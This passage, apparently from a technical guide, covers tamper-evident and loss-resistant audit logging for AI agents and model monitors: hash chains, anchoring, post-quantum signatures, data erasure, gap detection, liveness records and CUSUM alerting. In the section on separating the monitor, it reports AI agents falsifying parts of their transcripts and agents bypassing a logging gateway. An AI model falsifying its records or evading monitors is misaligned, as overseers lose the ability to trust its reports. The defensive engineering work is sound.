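The most complete recent system with published measurements is from September 2026. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, record each action of an AI agent as an event with eight fields. These cover what the agent proposed, which policy checks ran, whether a human approved, what actually ran, what changed, which documents and which code the agent used, and who delegated the task. The recorder chains the events and builds a Merkle tree over every 100 of them. It then links each tree's root M_t to the previous batch:

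R_t = H(M_t, R_{t−1})

Only R_t, a 32-byte value, goes to the outside anchor, which here is a public blockchain. Removing an entire batch breaks the links between the R values.

The researchers tampered with a log of 10,000 artificial events at ten positions, including the last two records. They then ran the checking program to see which layers of protection exposed each kind of tampering.

| Tampering | Chain only | Chain and Merkle trees | With outside anchor |
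|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a record | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Delete a record | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Reorder records | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Present a different version of the history | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The chain did not reveal changes to the final record because no later record referred to it. The Merkle tree revealed them because it already held that record's digest.

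In the first three rows, someone changes a record but leaves the later digests alone, which is easier to detect than what a determined attacker would do. An insider who recomputes every digest produces a valid chain with a different history. The last row covers this case, and the chain and the trees detected nothing without an anchor. An operator that chains its logs but never anchors them has protection against accidents and careless intruders, but very little against tampering by the operator itself.

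Recording an event with the full system took a median of 48 microseconds and used 512 bytes of storage, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging. About one event in a hundred took roughly 30 milliseconds because it closed a batch and the recorder had to sign the anchor, but an operator could run the signing in the background. These figures come from artificial workloads on a single Apple computer, though a replay of 38 real actions by coding agents showed the same pattern.

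The other measurements also suggest that speed is no obstacle. AuditWeave recorded 44,600 chained events a second, far more than any agent produces, though this was 93 times slower than adding entries to a plain list in memory. Kodathala measured at most 0.03 milliseconds for an entire aiAuthZ decision, including two encrypted database writes, while model calls took between 1.1 and 12.5 seconds. A write usually takes longer than 0.03 milliseconds if the program waits for the disk to confirm it. A program writing an evidence log should wait, so a real deployment may be somewhat slower.

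The cost of an anchor depends almost entirely on which blockchain holds it. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computing work for each anchor on a test network and multiplied it by assumed fees. One anchor comes to $6.89 on the main Ethereum blockchain and about a fifth of a cent on a cheaper network built on top of it. Anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $6,885 on the main blockchain and $2.30 on the cheaper network. If the lender anchored every five-minute reading, it would pay about $724,000 a year on the main blockchain and about $240 on the cheaper network.

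### Whether a blockchain adds anything

A blockchain is a log that many independent computers keep jointly, so that no single company can rewrite it. Bindschaedler and colleagues compare it with digests signed by the operator, with public logs like those of Certificate Transparency, and with timestamping authorities, which sign a digest together with the time. They argue that only a blockchain works without the parties agreeing in advance on whom to trust. They consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for internal audits, and accept that a public log or a timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler when the parties have already agreed on an auditor.

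The remaining case is a dispute between organisations with no common referee, for example when one company's agent delegates a task to another company's agent and the result does harm. Even there, the benefit is limited. The parties still have to learn from the operator which blockchain account is genuine. The blockchain holds only digests, so somebody must also keep the records and the Merkle proofs and be willing to hand them over. The experiments compared the blockchain with no anchor at all, so they don't show that it catches more than another company's log would.

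A blockchain has one advantage over a bare timestamping service: it publishes what it receives. A timestamping authority signs any digest that a customer sends. The lender could therefore get timestamps at 02:20 for two versions of its log and later produce whichever suited it. A public log makes both versions visible, and a witness that refuses to countersign a second version also protects against this.

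Mandato is intended to use "qualified" timestamps from a provider approved under eIDAS, the EU's regulation on electronic identification and trust services, because the timestamped data is then legally presumed to be intact. In a European court, the applicant's lawyers would have to disprove the timestamp. That may help the lender more than having many computers agree on a digest. A qualified timestamp and an auditor acting as witness would give this lender everything it needs from a blockchain.

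A log that the operator runs can't fill this role, however well it is built. Brömme notes that an append-only log inside the operator's systems may reveal tampering but still requires outsiders to trust the operator.

### Keys that change

Anyone who steals the monitor's signing key can sign false records, including backdated ones. Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey worked on this problem in the late 1990s, and Bindschaedler and colleagues still build on their research on secure audit logs. In Schneier and Kelsey's design, the logging machine starts with a secret key, and a trusted machine elsewhere keeps a copy. After each record, the logging machine replaces its key with a digest of that key and erases the old one.

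Suppose an intruder breaks in at 02:32 and finds the current key. The intruder can't use it to work out the key that protected the 02:15 record, because nobody can run a digest function in reverse. The intruder can therefore delete the old record but can't forge a substitute. The trusted machine can still check every record, since it can compute all the later keys from the first.

This works against intruders but not against a lender that secretly keeps the first key, so an outsider should generate that key and hold the only other copy. It also protects only records made before an intruder takes control of the machine. After that, no arrangement of keys or anchors can make new records trustworthy, a limit that Bindschaedler and colleagues adopt from Schneier and Kelsey.

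### Signatures that have to last for years

The signing method may also weaken while the records are still in use. On December 2, 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged the operators of national security systems to move immediately to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from the advisory's wording that 256-bit elliptic curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". Ed25519 and P-256 signatures, two of the most common kinds, use such curves.

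Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance already included the alternatives that Valsorda found telling. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, reports that the two companies confirmed that their unreleased models found the weaknesses behind the warning. The companies said that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the US post-quantum standards.

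The lender should start signing new records now with ML-DSA, the post-quantum signature method that Valsorda recommends. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) sets out NIST's plan for the wider move to such methods. Signatures from the largest version of ML-DSA are about 4.6 kilobytes, compared with 64 bytes for Ed25519, so the operator of a system that records thousands of agent actions a minute may prefer to sign one Merkle root per batch.

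One ML-DSA signature on the chain's latest digest, with a fresh anchor, protects every earlier record. This works because the links in the chain depend on SHA-256 rather than elliptic curves, and Brömme notes that NIST still approves SHA-256. The lender has to add the signature and anchor before forging elliptic-curve signatures becomes practical, because afterwards nobody can tell an old signature from a new forgery.

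The digest and signature methods may have to change again. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that the NSA also wants operators to be able to switch algorithms easily. Each record should name the methods it uses, so that a program written years later can check it using the same methods.

### Erasing personal data without breaking the chain

Deleting a record breaks a hash chain, but data protection law may require the lender to delete the personal data in the record. The usual solution is to store that data outside the chain and include only its digest in the chain.

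In aiAuthZ, each log row stores sensitive content, such as messages and tool results, in encrypted columns. The row's digest covers the decision and the digests of the content, but not the encrypted columns. When the retention period ends, a program empties those columns, marks the row as redacted, and adds an entry to the chain recording the redaction. It never deletes a row. The chain still passes every check and still shows what the gateway decided and when.

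The lender could do the same with each application. The chained record would hold the application number, the score, the decision and a digest of the form. If the lender later deleted the form, the chain would still show whether anyone had changed the score, but nobody could check what income the applicant had declared.

A plain digest can reveal short or predictable content. If the digest covers only an applicant's annual income, a program can find the income within seconds by computing the digest of every whole-dollar amount up to a million and comparing each one. The lender should add a long random number to the form before computing the digest, store that number with the form, and delete the two together.

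Erasing records from backups is harder. Kodathala calls the aiAuthZ method "crypto-erasure", but the program deletes the encrypted text and keeps the master key that decrypts it, so an old backup of the same rows would still be readable. If each record had its own key, destroying that key would make the backup copies unreadable too.

Agent Flight Recorder encrypts each event under a separate key. It derives these keys from a batch key, and the batch key from a master secret. Bindschaedler and colleagues warn that deleting one event's key achieves nothing while the batch key exists, because anybody holding the batch key can derive the event's key again. By the same reasoning, deleting the batch key achieves nothing while the master secret exists. Giving each event an independent random key avoids the problem but requires storing many keys securely.

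Whether any of this satisfies the GDPR is a legal question, and Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that it does. The answer depends partly on whether the remaining data can still be traced to a person. An application number can be traced as long as the lender keeps a list of who had which number.

### Why the watched system must not write its own evidence

Signing, linking and anchoring preserve a record but do not check whether it is true. If the scoring service reports the approved digest while running the outdated file, and the monitor relies on that report, the monitor will sign, link and anchor a false "pass" that nobody can later correct without the change showing.

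*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) proposes signed receipts that tie each agent action to the exact version of the policy that allowed it. The agent and a separate governance service both sign each receipt. The agent's signature adds little when the agent itself is at fault. The scheme's guarantees assume that the service's key stays secure and that the receipts reach a log nobody can rewrite, and the operator has to arrange both.

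A system that can write to its own log and use the signing key can give a false record a valid signature. AI agents have already tried to falsify their records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with Redwood Research, found that about 7% of the agent transcripts it evaluated from an incident at OpenAI were false in places, all on a small scale. OpenAI stated that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see. An operator can be confident about whether such attempts changed its logs only if it has a second record that the agents could not reach.

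The lender's monitor should therefore run on a separate machine, under an account that the scoring service can't use, and keep its signing key there. It should also take its own readings where it can, because a monitor that only signs what the service sends still relies on the service to report accurately.

aiAuthZ applies the same principle to agents by keeping its rules, keys and log on a host for which the agent has no credentials. Even so, when Kodathala left two agent programs' built-in file, web and command tools switched on, the model used those tools and never went through the gateway. The log was out of the agent's reach, and so were the agent's actions out of the log's.

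Even for a simple scoring model, separation does not stop an attacker who controls the server from feeding the monitor false readings. Remote attestation is meant to address this. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest also attesting the component that captures an agent's actions. An administrator who controls both machines can still defeat the whole arrangement, so the lender should have different people deploy its models and run its monitor.

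## How records go missing and how the loss is noticed

A signature protects only a record that exists, and a hash chain that has lost its newest records in a crash still passes its checks. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers injected 28 omissions and fabrications. A hash chain covering the log kept by the AI agent's own software flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28.

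### From the monitor's memory to the disk

The lender's 02:15 record, number 48,211, goes through five steps before it is safe:

1. The monitor builds and signs the record in its own memory.
2. It adds the record to a queue, a waiting list in memory, so that slow storage doesn't delay the 02:20 reading.
3. A sending program takes the record from the queue and sends it to the log server.
4. The log server writes the record to a file, but the operating system keeps the new data in memory for a while because disks are slow.
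5. The operating system copies the data to the disk, which is called synchronisation. The record is now in durable storage, meaning that it will survive a crash or a power cut.

A record is lost if the monitor crashes while the record is still in the queue, or if the log server loses power between steps 4 and 5. Many programs report success after step 4, so the monitor may have deleted its own copy by then.

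A queue can also fill up. Suppose the monitor can't reach the log server from 02:12 to 03:02, and its queue has room for six records. The monitor produces ten in that time, so four are lost. If the queue discards the oldest records, it loses the readings from 02:15 to 02:30, and the log first shows the wrong file at 02:35. If the queue rejects new records, it loses the readings from 02:45 to 03:00, including the two good ones after the repair. The next good reading in the log is then at 03:05, and the lender has to review 1,650 applications instead of 1,350. Keeping the queue on the monitor's disk would avoid both problems, since these records take up little space.

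Standard logging software can lose records even at its default settings. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, replayed recorded sessions of AI agents and logged them with ordinary telemetry tools left at their defaults. In the main test, he killed the two relays that forwarded the logs and restarted them 15 to 45 seconds later. Senders dropped some batches after their last retry failed, and one relay skipped the lines written while it was down. The combined logs contained the true number of actions in only 2 of the 277 runs he scored.

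Heavy use causes further losses. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) measured a log that silently lost 9.66% of its records when two programs wrote to it at once, and 31.32% with eight. According to *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025), existing tamper-evident loggers dropped up to 98% of records under high load. The lender's monitor writes one record every five minutes and should have neither problem, but a company that logs hundreds of busy agents might have both.

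### Acknowledging a record before or after storing it

An acknowledgement tells the sender that its record or request has gone through. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, August 2026) examines when a system should send one. Beshane's prototype checks each AI request against a policy and returns a decision with a signed receipt. If it answers before storing the record, a crash in between can leave an action with no evidence. If it stores the record first, every request has to wait for the disk. Beshane points out that no queue or cryptographic proof removes this trade-off.

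The prototype has three modes. In buffered mode, it passes the record to the operating system and immediately returns a receipt that marks the record as not durable. In data synchronisation mode, it waits until the record's contents are on the disk. In full synchronisation mode, it also waits until details about the file, such as its modification time, are on the disk. In both synchronisation modes, the receipt marks the record as durable.

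After a crash, the prototype removes a half-written record at the end of a log file but does not open a log with damage anywhere else. It also checks that the sequence numbers run from zero without a gap. If a caller repeats a request because it never received an answer, the prototype returns the original decision and adds no second record. If a write fails, the prototype stops accepting new requests, because continuing could leave records missing from the log.

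Any record with a "durable" receipt should survive a crash, provided the operating system and the disk work as documented. If the disk is destroyed, the record is lost, because there is no second copy. An operator could also erase recent records by restoring an older, valid copy of the whole log. But a caller who kept the receipt can demand the matching record, and the operator's failure to produce it would expose the loss.

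Beshane measured the cost on an Apple M4 Pro computer with four requests running at a time:

| Mode | Median time per request | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| Policy check with no record | 0.0009 milliseconds | 1,717,597 |
| Buffered | 0.14 milliseconds | 27,193 |
| Data synchronisation | 16 milliseconds | 240 |
| Full synchronisation | 16 milliseconds | 244 |

The system ran about 112 times slower when it waited for the disk than when it buffered records. Running more requests at once didn't help, because each record had to wait for the one before it.

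Waiting for the disk slows a system much less if it is already slow for other reasons. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) studied a service that decides whether AI agents may use their tools and stores each decision in a database before answering. One program adding to one chain added 56 records a second when it waited for the disk and 70 when it didn't. It spent most of its time on exchanges with the database and other processing.

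Shaw also tested whether the records survived real faults. In 13 different tests, he crashed, froze, slowed or cut off the service and the programs it relied on, or filled up its storage. Callers received 125,112 decisions, and every one was in the log. He then changed one setting so that the database confirmed records before they reached the disk, and crashed the database five times. The log lost seven decisions that callers had already received, at least one in each crash, but all five hash chains still passed their checks.

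When a service records its decision before answering, a record of permission does not prove that the action took place. In Shaw's main tests, 287 requests received no answer even though the service had recorded a decision.

The lender can apply the same principle to its monitor with almost no overhead. The monitor should keep record 48,211 on its own disk until the log server confirms that it has synchronised its copy. If the confirmation is lost and the monitor sends the record again, the server can use the record number to identify and discard the duplicate.

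### OpenAI's missing audit logs

Records can be lost because a program never sends them to storage. In November 2025, OpenAI split one large internal service into several smaller ones. Its API audit log, which records administrative changes to a customer's account, depended on an environment variable, a setting that a program reads from the system it runs on. According to OpenAI's incident report, the company didn't set this variable correctly for one of the new services, so that service dropped the audit events for every endpoint it had taken over.

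An unrelated fault in the same publishing path had disrupted monitoring, and OpenAI had no alert for a drop in the number of audit events. It learned of the loss from a customer's report. It opened an incident at 4:47 PM Pacific time on February 19, 2026, and engineers found log messages about the failed attempts to publish. They deployed a fix at 7:04 PM, after roughly three months of losses.

The loss affected 18 types of event, including the creation and deletion of API keys, changes to users and projects, and changes to rate limits. OpenAI asked its cloud provider, Azure, for detailed histories of the database, but Azure had none available. OpenAI's own pipelines for copying database changes hadn't kept all of them. On February 22, OpenAI began rebuilding what records it could from the data it still had.

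The rebuilt entries lack the "actor" field, which identifies the user, service account or key behind a change and can include an IP address. OpenAI had not stored these details anywhere else. For six types of update, it could recover only the latest change to each item. If an intruder raised a project's rate limit in December and restored it in January, the rebuilt log would show, at most, that somebody changed the limit in January.

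OpenAI made several changes:

- It restored publishing and checked that the services producing audit logs were working correctly.
- It made publishing errors visible and added error metrics for them.
- It added separate monitoring for unexpected drops in volume, by event type.
- It began adding actor details to its database objects as a second source for recovery.

Volume monitoring is probably the most useful of these because it can detect a loss whatever the cause. Error metrics help only if the failing program detects the fault.

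### Sequence numbers and gap alarms

The *HANSARD* architecture, an August 2026 design for investigating groups of AI agents, uses sequence numbers to detect missing records. Separate recorders, called witnesses, observe five kinds of event: model calls, tool uses, messages between agents, memory writes, and delegations. Each witness numbers the entries in each channel consecutively. If entry 48,212 follows entry 48,210, the system raises a gap alarm.

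The monitor has to assign each record's sequence number when it takes the reading, before the record enters the queue. If the log server assigns numbers on arrival instead, the next record to arrive will get the number the lost one would have had, and no gap will appear.

A gap alarm also can't go off until a later record arrives. If the lender's log server received number 48,210 at 02:10 and nothing more until 48,219 at 02:55, it could not detect the eight missing records before 02:55. If no later record arrived, it would never detect them. For this reason, numbering might not have exposed OpenAI's loss. If the misconfigured service had numbered its own events, it would still have published none of them, so no later number would have arrived to reveal a gap.

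An action that bypasses every witness is never numbered, so it leaves no gap in the numbering. *HANSARD* therefore has the operator publish a signed "readiness profile" before the system starts, listing the channels it records and those it knows it doesn't. Investigators can then tell lost evidence from evidence the operator never planned to collect. The design is sensible, but nobody has yet built and tested the whole system.

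### Liveness records

A monitor sends a liveness record at regular intervals to show that it is running. Many systems call this record a heartbeat, but OpenClaw uses that name for a timer that wakes an agent to do work. Because liveness records should arrive on a known schedule, another machine can detect when one is missing without waiting for the monitor to recover.

*Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (Gosmar, Coin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard rule for noticing when an agent stops reporting. Each agent declares how often it will report, from every second to every 300 seconds. If a status server receives nothing for 2.5 intervals, it marks the agent "unreachable" and labels its last known task as stale. If the lender's monitor reported every minute and sent its last report at 02:00, the server would mark it unreachable at 02:02:30.

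The factor of 2.5 allows for one lost message and some delay. Suppose the network independently loses 1% of the monitor's messages. An alert after a single missing message would go off falsely about 14 times a day, compared with about once a week for an alert after two in a row.

A program can keep sending liveness records after its real work has stopped, especially if a separate part of it sends them. Gosmar and colleagues suggest sending them from the main work loop, with a counter that rises whenever the agent makes progress. The lender's monitor could include the number of its last completed reading in each record. If that number stayed at 48,208 for more than five minutes, the monitor would be running but no longer checking the model.

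A monitor that checks for silence should not depend on the system it monitors. The deployed voice assistant in *Muslim* (2026) runs its agent and its website on separate hosts, so the agent can stop while the website keeps answering normally. The agent therefore sends heartbeats to a monitor outside both. In Wu's study of silent failures, a watchdog program crashed and stayed down for seven days because nothing was monitoring it. The watchdog now updates a file at regular intervals, and an independent job checks the file's age.

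### Expected volumes and test events

A program can drop some of its records even while its liveness records show that it is running. Counting the records can expose the loss. The lender's monitor should produce 12 readings an hour, and the batch log should contain one score for every application sent. A shortfall in either count is a fault.

If an operator doesn't know in advance how many records to expect, they can compare the count for each event type with its usual volume. The total alone is too crude, because losing a type that makes up 2% of the log would look like a slightly quiet day. Missing records of rare events are harder to detect this way. If an event happens at random three times a day on average, about 5% of ordinary days (e⁻³) will have none, so an alert after one silent day would go off falsely about 18 times a year. For an event that happens once a month on average, three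 months of silence would be equally strong evidence of a fault.

Causing a harmless event and looking for its record is much quicker. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes such a test on Microsoft's tool for building AI agents. In August 2025, the researchers created an agent, changed its settings, waited 24 hours, and searched Microsoft's activity log. Four types of change that Microsoft had documented as logged were missing. These included changes to an agent's authentication and conversation logging, so an intruder could have opened an agent to anonymous users and turned off its conversation log without leaving a record of either change.

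Microsoft fixed all four by October 5. In November, Datadog repeated the test and found that two were again failing to appear reliably. They were still unreliable in March 2026, when Microsoft's engineers said they could not reproduce the problem. An operator should therefore run such tests on a schedule, not only once after a repair.

### A second source

Missing records may be unrecoverable even after the loss is detected. In September 2024, a bug in one of Microsoft's monitoring agents began to interrupt the collection of cloud security logs. Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers’ cloud security logs* reports that Microsoft detected the problem within three days but needed two more weeks to introduce a partial workaround. Microsoft could not recover some of the data.

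A second record is most useful if it doesn't share the first one's queue, settings and storage. OpenAI advised affected customers to consult their own identity and change-management logs. If the lender's scoring service attaches the loaded model's digest to every score, the batch log will show which model was running even when the monitor's records are missing.

Investigators can also use two incomplete logs to estimate how many actions are missing from both. Suppose one log contains 80 of an agent's actions and another contains 50, with 40 in common. The first log contains 40 of the second log's 50, or 80%. If it contains the same share of all the agent's actions, the agent took about 100. The two logs together contain 90, so about ten actions are in neither.

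Theodoro tested a version of this method that compared telemetry with the final state of the data the agents had worked on. Its estimated range contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs. He excluded another 23 runs because of problems with their data, and counting those as failures would put the result just under his 90% target. Without the record of the final state, the range contained the true number in only 10 of the 277 runs.

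The method assumes that an action missing from one log is no more likely than any other to be missing from the second. In a simulation, Theodoro made the logs lose a fifth more of the actions that left no trace in the final state. The estimated range then contained the true number only 19% of the time but was barely wider than before, so an investigator would have had no warning that it was unreliable. Even a correct estimate of the number of missing actions doesn't identify them.

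### Recording silence as "unknown"

A missing record is ambiguous. If software treats it as a sign that nothing is wrong, someone can swap a model file unnoticed by stopping the monitor first.

Amazon's cloud monitoring service lets the operator choose how an alarm treats missing data. AWS's *Configuring how CloudWatch alarms treat missing data* lists four settings. If the lender's monitor stopped after a good reading at 02:00, they would have these effects once the alarm had no recent readings left to evaluate:

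| Setting | Treatment of missing data | State of the lender's alarm |
|---|---|---|
| notBreaching | Good | OK |
| ignore | Keep the current state | OK |
| missing (the default) | No data | Insufficient data |
| breaching | Bad | Alarm |

AWS suggests that "breaching" may suit a measurement that should arrive continually, and "notBreaching" may suit a measurement that appears only when there is an error. The lender's readings should arrive continually, so their absence should trigger an alert. But the stored entry should be "unknown", because "fail" would falsely imply that the monitor had seen a wrong file. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly recommends recording missing events as logging failures and keeping the gap visible in any reconstruction.

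Programs that check records can make the same mistake. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) describes a program that verified an audit log's hash chain and returned "ok" after somebody had deleted the whole log. Another program scored two measurements as passing although nobody had taken them. Wu found these faults by asking what each check would report if the thing it checked had already failed. The lender can test for the first fault by giving its verifier an empty log, which should produce an error.

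### A monitor that stops at 02:00

Suppose the lender's monitor takes a good reading at 02:00 and then crashes. The outdated model file still loads at 02:12, and the correct one still returns at 02:52. Without liveness records, nobody notices the crash until an engineer restarts the monitor at 08:00, but an engineer would restart it at 02:20 if it wrote a liveness record every minute and an alert fired when the records stopped.

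| Time | Status without liveness records | Status with liveness records |
|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | Pass | Pass |
| 02:02:30 | Pass, from the 02:00 reading | Unknown since 02:00, alert sent |
| 02:12 | Pass, from the 02:00 reading | Unknown |
| 02:20 | Pass, from the 02:00 reading | Fail |
| 02:55 | Pass, from the 02:00 reading | Pass |
| 08:00 | Pass, from a new reading | Pass |

Without liveness records, the lender has two good readings six hours apart and no sign of a fault. The sequence numbers have no break, because the monitor took no readings while it was down. Its 02:00 record is number 48,208 and its 08:00 record is number 48,209. Somebody has to compare the records' times to notice the forensic gap. If an applicant later proves that one score from that night was wrong, the lender will have to doubt the scores of all 7,200 applications processed between 02:00 and the end of the batch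 at 06:00.

With liveness records, the lender learns of the problem that night and has to review the 1,650 applications scored between the good readings at 02:00 and 02:55. If the engineer had slept through the alert, the lender would still have 7,200 doubtful applications, but the log would show the gap, so the lender would know to review them.

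## From a bad reading to an alert and a response

Operators choose an alert rule in advance to determine whether a failed reading, such as the lender's at 02:15, is enough to wake an engineer. If the rule is too sensitive, false alarms wake people until they stop paying attention, but real faults run for longer under a rule that is too strict.

### Fixed thresholds

The simplest rule is to send an alert whenever a single reading crosses a fixed threshold. It works well for digests, because chance can't cause a mismatch. A false alarm from a digest check usually means somebody forgot to update the approved list.

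Statistical checks are harder because their readings vary even when nothing is wrong. At the 60% approval rate assumed earlier, the approved model passes an average of 90 of the 150 applicants it scores in five minutes. This number varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 6. If the monitor sends an alert at 75 approvals or fewer, just under 1% of readings will trigger it while the right model is running. If the outdated model is running and passes only 50% of applicants, just over half of readings will trigger the alert.

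A monitor that takes a reading every five minutes takes 288 a day. With a 1% false-alarm rate, it would send about three false alerts a day, or 86 in 30 days, if applications arrived at the batch's rate around the clock. If there were one real fault in those 30 days, only one alert in 87 would be real. An engineer who has got up for dozens of false alerts will probably be slow to answer the real one.

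The lender could lower the threshold to 67 approvals. That would cut false alarms to about one a month, but only 11% of the outdated model's readings would then cross the threshold.

### Two failures in a row

Another option is to send an alert only after two failures in a row. If false alarms are independent, the chance of two in a row is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000, so the lender would get a false alert about once every 35 days. With one real fault every 30 days, slightly more than half of all alerts would be real.

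Requiring two failed readings in a row delays the alert by at least one interval. For the outdated file, the digest check would send its alert at 02:20 instead of 02:15, after another 150 wrong scores. The delay is longer if readings can miss a fault. If each reading independently has a 50% chance of detecting it, the first failure takes two readings on average, but two failures in a row take six. A fault shorter than ten minutes may show in only one reading, and the rule will then miss it.

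False alarms also tend to cluster. An advertisement might attract weaker applicants for 20 minutes and lower several readings in a row. If half of all false alarms are followed immediately by another, the lender will get about five false alerts a week instead of one every 35 days.

The lender could instead require two different checks to fail at the same time. If each check gives a false alarm on 1% of readings, independently of the other, both will fail by chance about once in 10,000 readings, and the alert doesn't have to wait for the next reading. But a fault that only one of the checks can detect won't trigger an alert.

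### Cumulative sums

These rules ignore readings that are only slightly low, even if there are many of them. Suppose the outdated model approves 56% of applicants, or 84 in each group of 150. With the threshold at 67 approvals, the monitor would take about 280 readings on average, or nearly a full day, to detect this. Yet 20 readings averaging 84 instead of 90 would be strong evidence of a change.

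The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, a method introduced by the statistician E. S. Page, adds up this evidence. After each reading, the monitor updates a score:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − k)

Here S_t is the score after reading t, x_t measures how far the reading is in the bad direction, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The monitor sends an alert when the score passes a limit h.

For the lender, let x_t be the number of standard deviations by which approvals fall below 90, so 78 approvals give x_t = 2. The drop from 90 to 84 is one standard deviation, and the lender sets k to half of that, 0.5. While the right model is running, x_t averages zero, so the score tends to fall by 0.5 per reading. The score can't go below zero, so a long run of good readings can't hide a later fault. With the outdated model, x_t averages 1 and the score rises by about 0.5 per reading.

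If the score is zero at 02:15, the next five readings might look like this:

| Time | Approvals out of 150 | x_t | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02:20 | 87 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 02:25 | 81 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 02:30 | 90 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 02:35 | 78 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 02:40 | 84 | 1.0 | 2.5 |

The limit depends on how many false alarms the lender will accept. Let γ be the lowest acceptable mean number of readings between false alarms. In the standard version of the method, each reading adds the logarithm of the ratio between its likelihood during the fault and its likelihood in normal operation. For a drop of one standard deviation in normally distributed readings, this logarithm is exactly x_t − 0.5, and the lender's approval counts are close to normally distributed. *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015) shows that, in this version, a limit of at least ln(γ) keeps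 false alarms at least γ readings apart on average.

The average amount that each reading adds during a fault is the information per reading, D, also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The score has to climb to about ln(γ) at a rate of D per reading, so the delay is approximately

ln(γ)/D

If the lender accepts one false alarm every 30 days, γ is 8,640 and ln(γ) is about 9.06. With D = 0.5, detection takes about 18 readings, or 90 minutes at five-minute intervals. The single threshold at 67 approvals has a similar false-alarm rate but takes about 15 times as long to detect the problem.

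No other method can do much better than Page's. According to *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026), ln(γ)/D is a lower limit on the average delay of any procedure when γ is large. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, explains that no procedure has the shortest delay for every starting time of a fault. Lorden therefore judged procedures by their worst-case delay, and in 1971 he showed that Page's method approaches the best possible result as γ grows. *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) summarises later work that found the method exactly optimal by Lorden's standard for every γ.

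By the formula, making false alarms ten times rarer adds only ln(10)/0.5, or about five readings, to the detection time. A smaller drop in the pass rate delays detection much more. If the outdated model passes 58% of applicants instead of 56%, the drop is half as large and D is a quarter as large, so detection takes about 73 readings, or six hours, which is the length of the whole batch. Better statistics can't shorten this, so the lender would need readings that carry more information, such as digests or test applications.

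The lender's 40-minute fault is too short for this method to detect if the pass rate drops only to 56%. The score would reach about 4, then drift back down after the repair. If the outdated model instead passes 50% of applicants, the score rises by about 2 per reading, and the alert would come at around 02:40.

The operator has to choose k and h before knowing what the fault will look like. Documentation from the statistics company SAS describes using tables to choose values that make the average wait for an alert long in normal operation and short after a shift of a given size. Like any comparison with a baseline, the method will also react to a lasting change in the applicants.

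### Four delays between a fault and its end

Sending an alert does not stop a fault. The time from the start of a fault to its containment has four parts:

- **Detection** ends at the first reading that shows the fault.
- **Notification** ends when somebody who can act has read the alert, and includes any wait for a second failed reading.
- **Decision** ends when that person chooses what to do.
- **Containment** ends when the system has stopped doing harm.

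Suppose the lender's 02:15 alert led to the repair at 02:52:

| Stage | Period | Minutes | Wrong scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 02:12 to 02:15 | 3 | 90 |
| Notification | 02:15 to 02:27 | 12 | 360 |
| Decision | 02:27 to 02:45 | 18 | 540 |
| Containment | 02:45 to 02:52 | 7 | 210 |

Taking readings every minute would have saved only about two minutes here. The engineer could have saved up to 25 minutes and avoided up to 750 wrong scores by pausing the batch at 02:27 and looking for the cause afterwards. The applications could have waited until morning. An operator should therefore measure the later stages separately from detection. *SoK*, a survey of attacks on AI agents (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), includes time-to-contain among its proposed security metrics.

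### Knight Capital's unread emails

The trading firm Knight Capital sent its staff 97 emails about an error before it lost more than $460 million. It had an early warning but failed at every later stage. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the fault to a technician who copied new code to only seven of the eight servers that ran the firm's order router. The eighth still had code that Knight had stopped using in 2003.

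The first email went out at about 8:01 AM, 89 minutes before the market opened. It gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Power Peg was the name of the old code. Staff generally didn't read emails of this type when they arrived, and nobody used them to diagnose the problem after the market opened.

At the opening, senior staff saw an unusually large position building up in one of the firm's accounts. The account had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it didn't stop the router. The monitoring tool didn't display limits or send automatic alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

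Knight had no procedure for halting the router and no guidance on when to disconnect it from the market. Its technology staff looked for the cause while the orders kept going out. To try to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and those servers began running the old code too. The loss averaged about $10 million a minute over the 45 minutes.

The SEC suggests that a second person checking the installation, or a procedure for monitoring the emails, could have prevented the failure. It also faults Knight for not comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it. A fixed threshold would have been enough for this check, since 212 orders went in and millions came out. Knight had automatic shutdowns for some of one trading group's strategies when they exceeded set limits, but it had nothing similar for the router.

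### OpenAI's warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion

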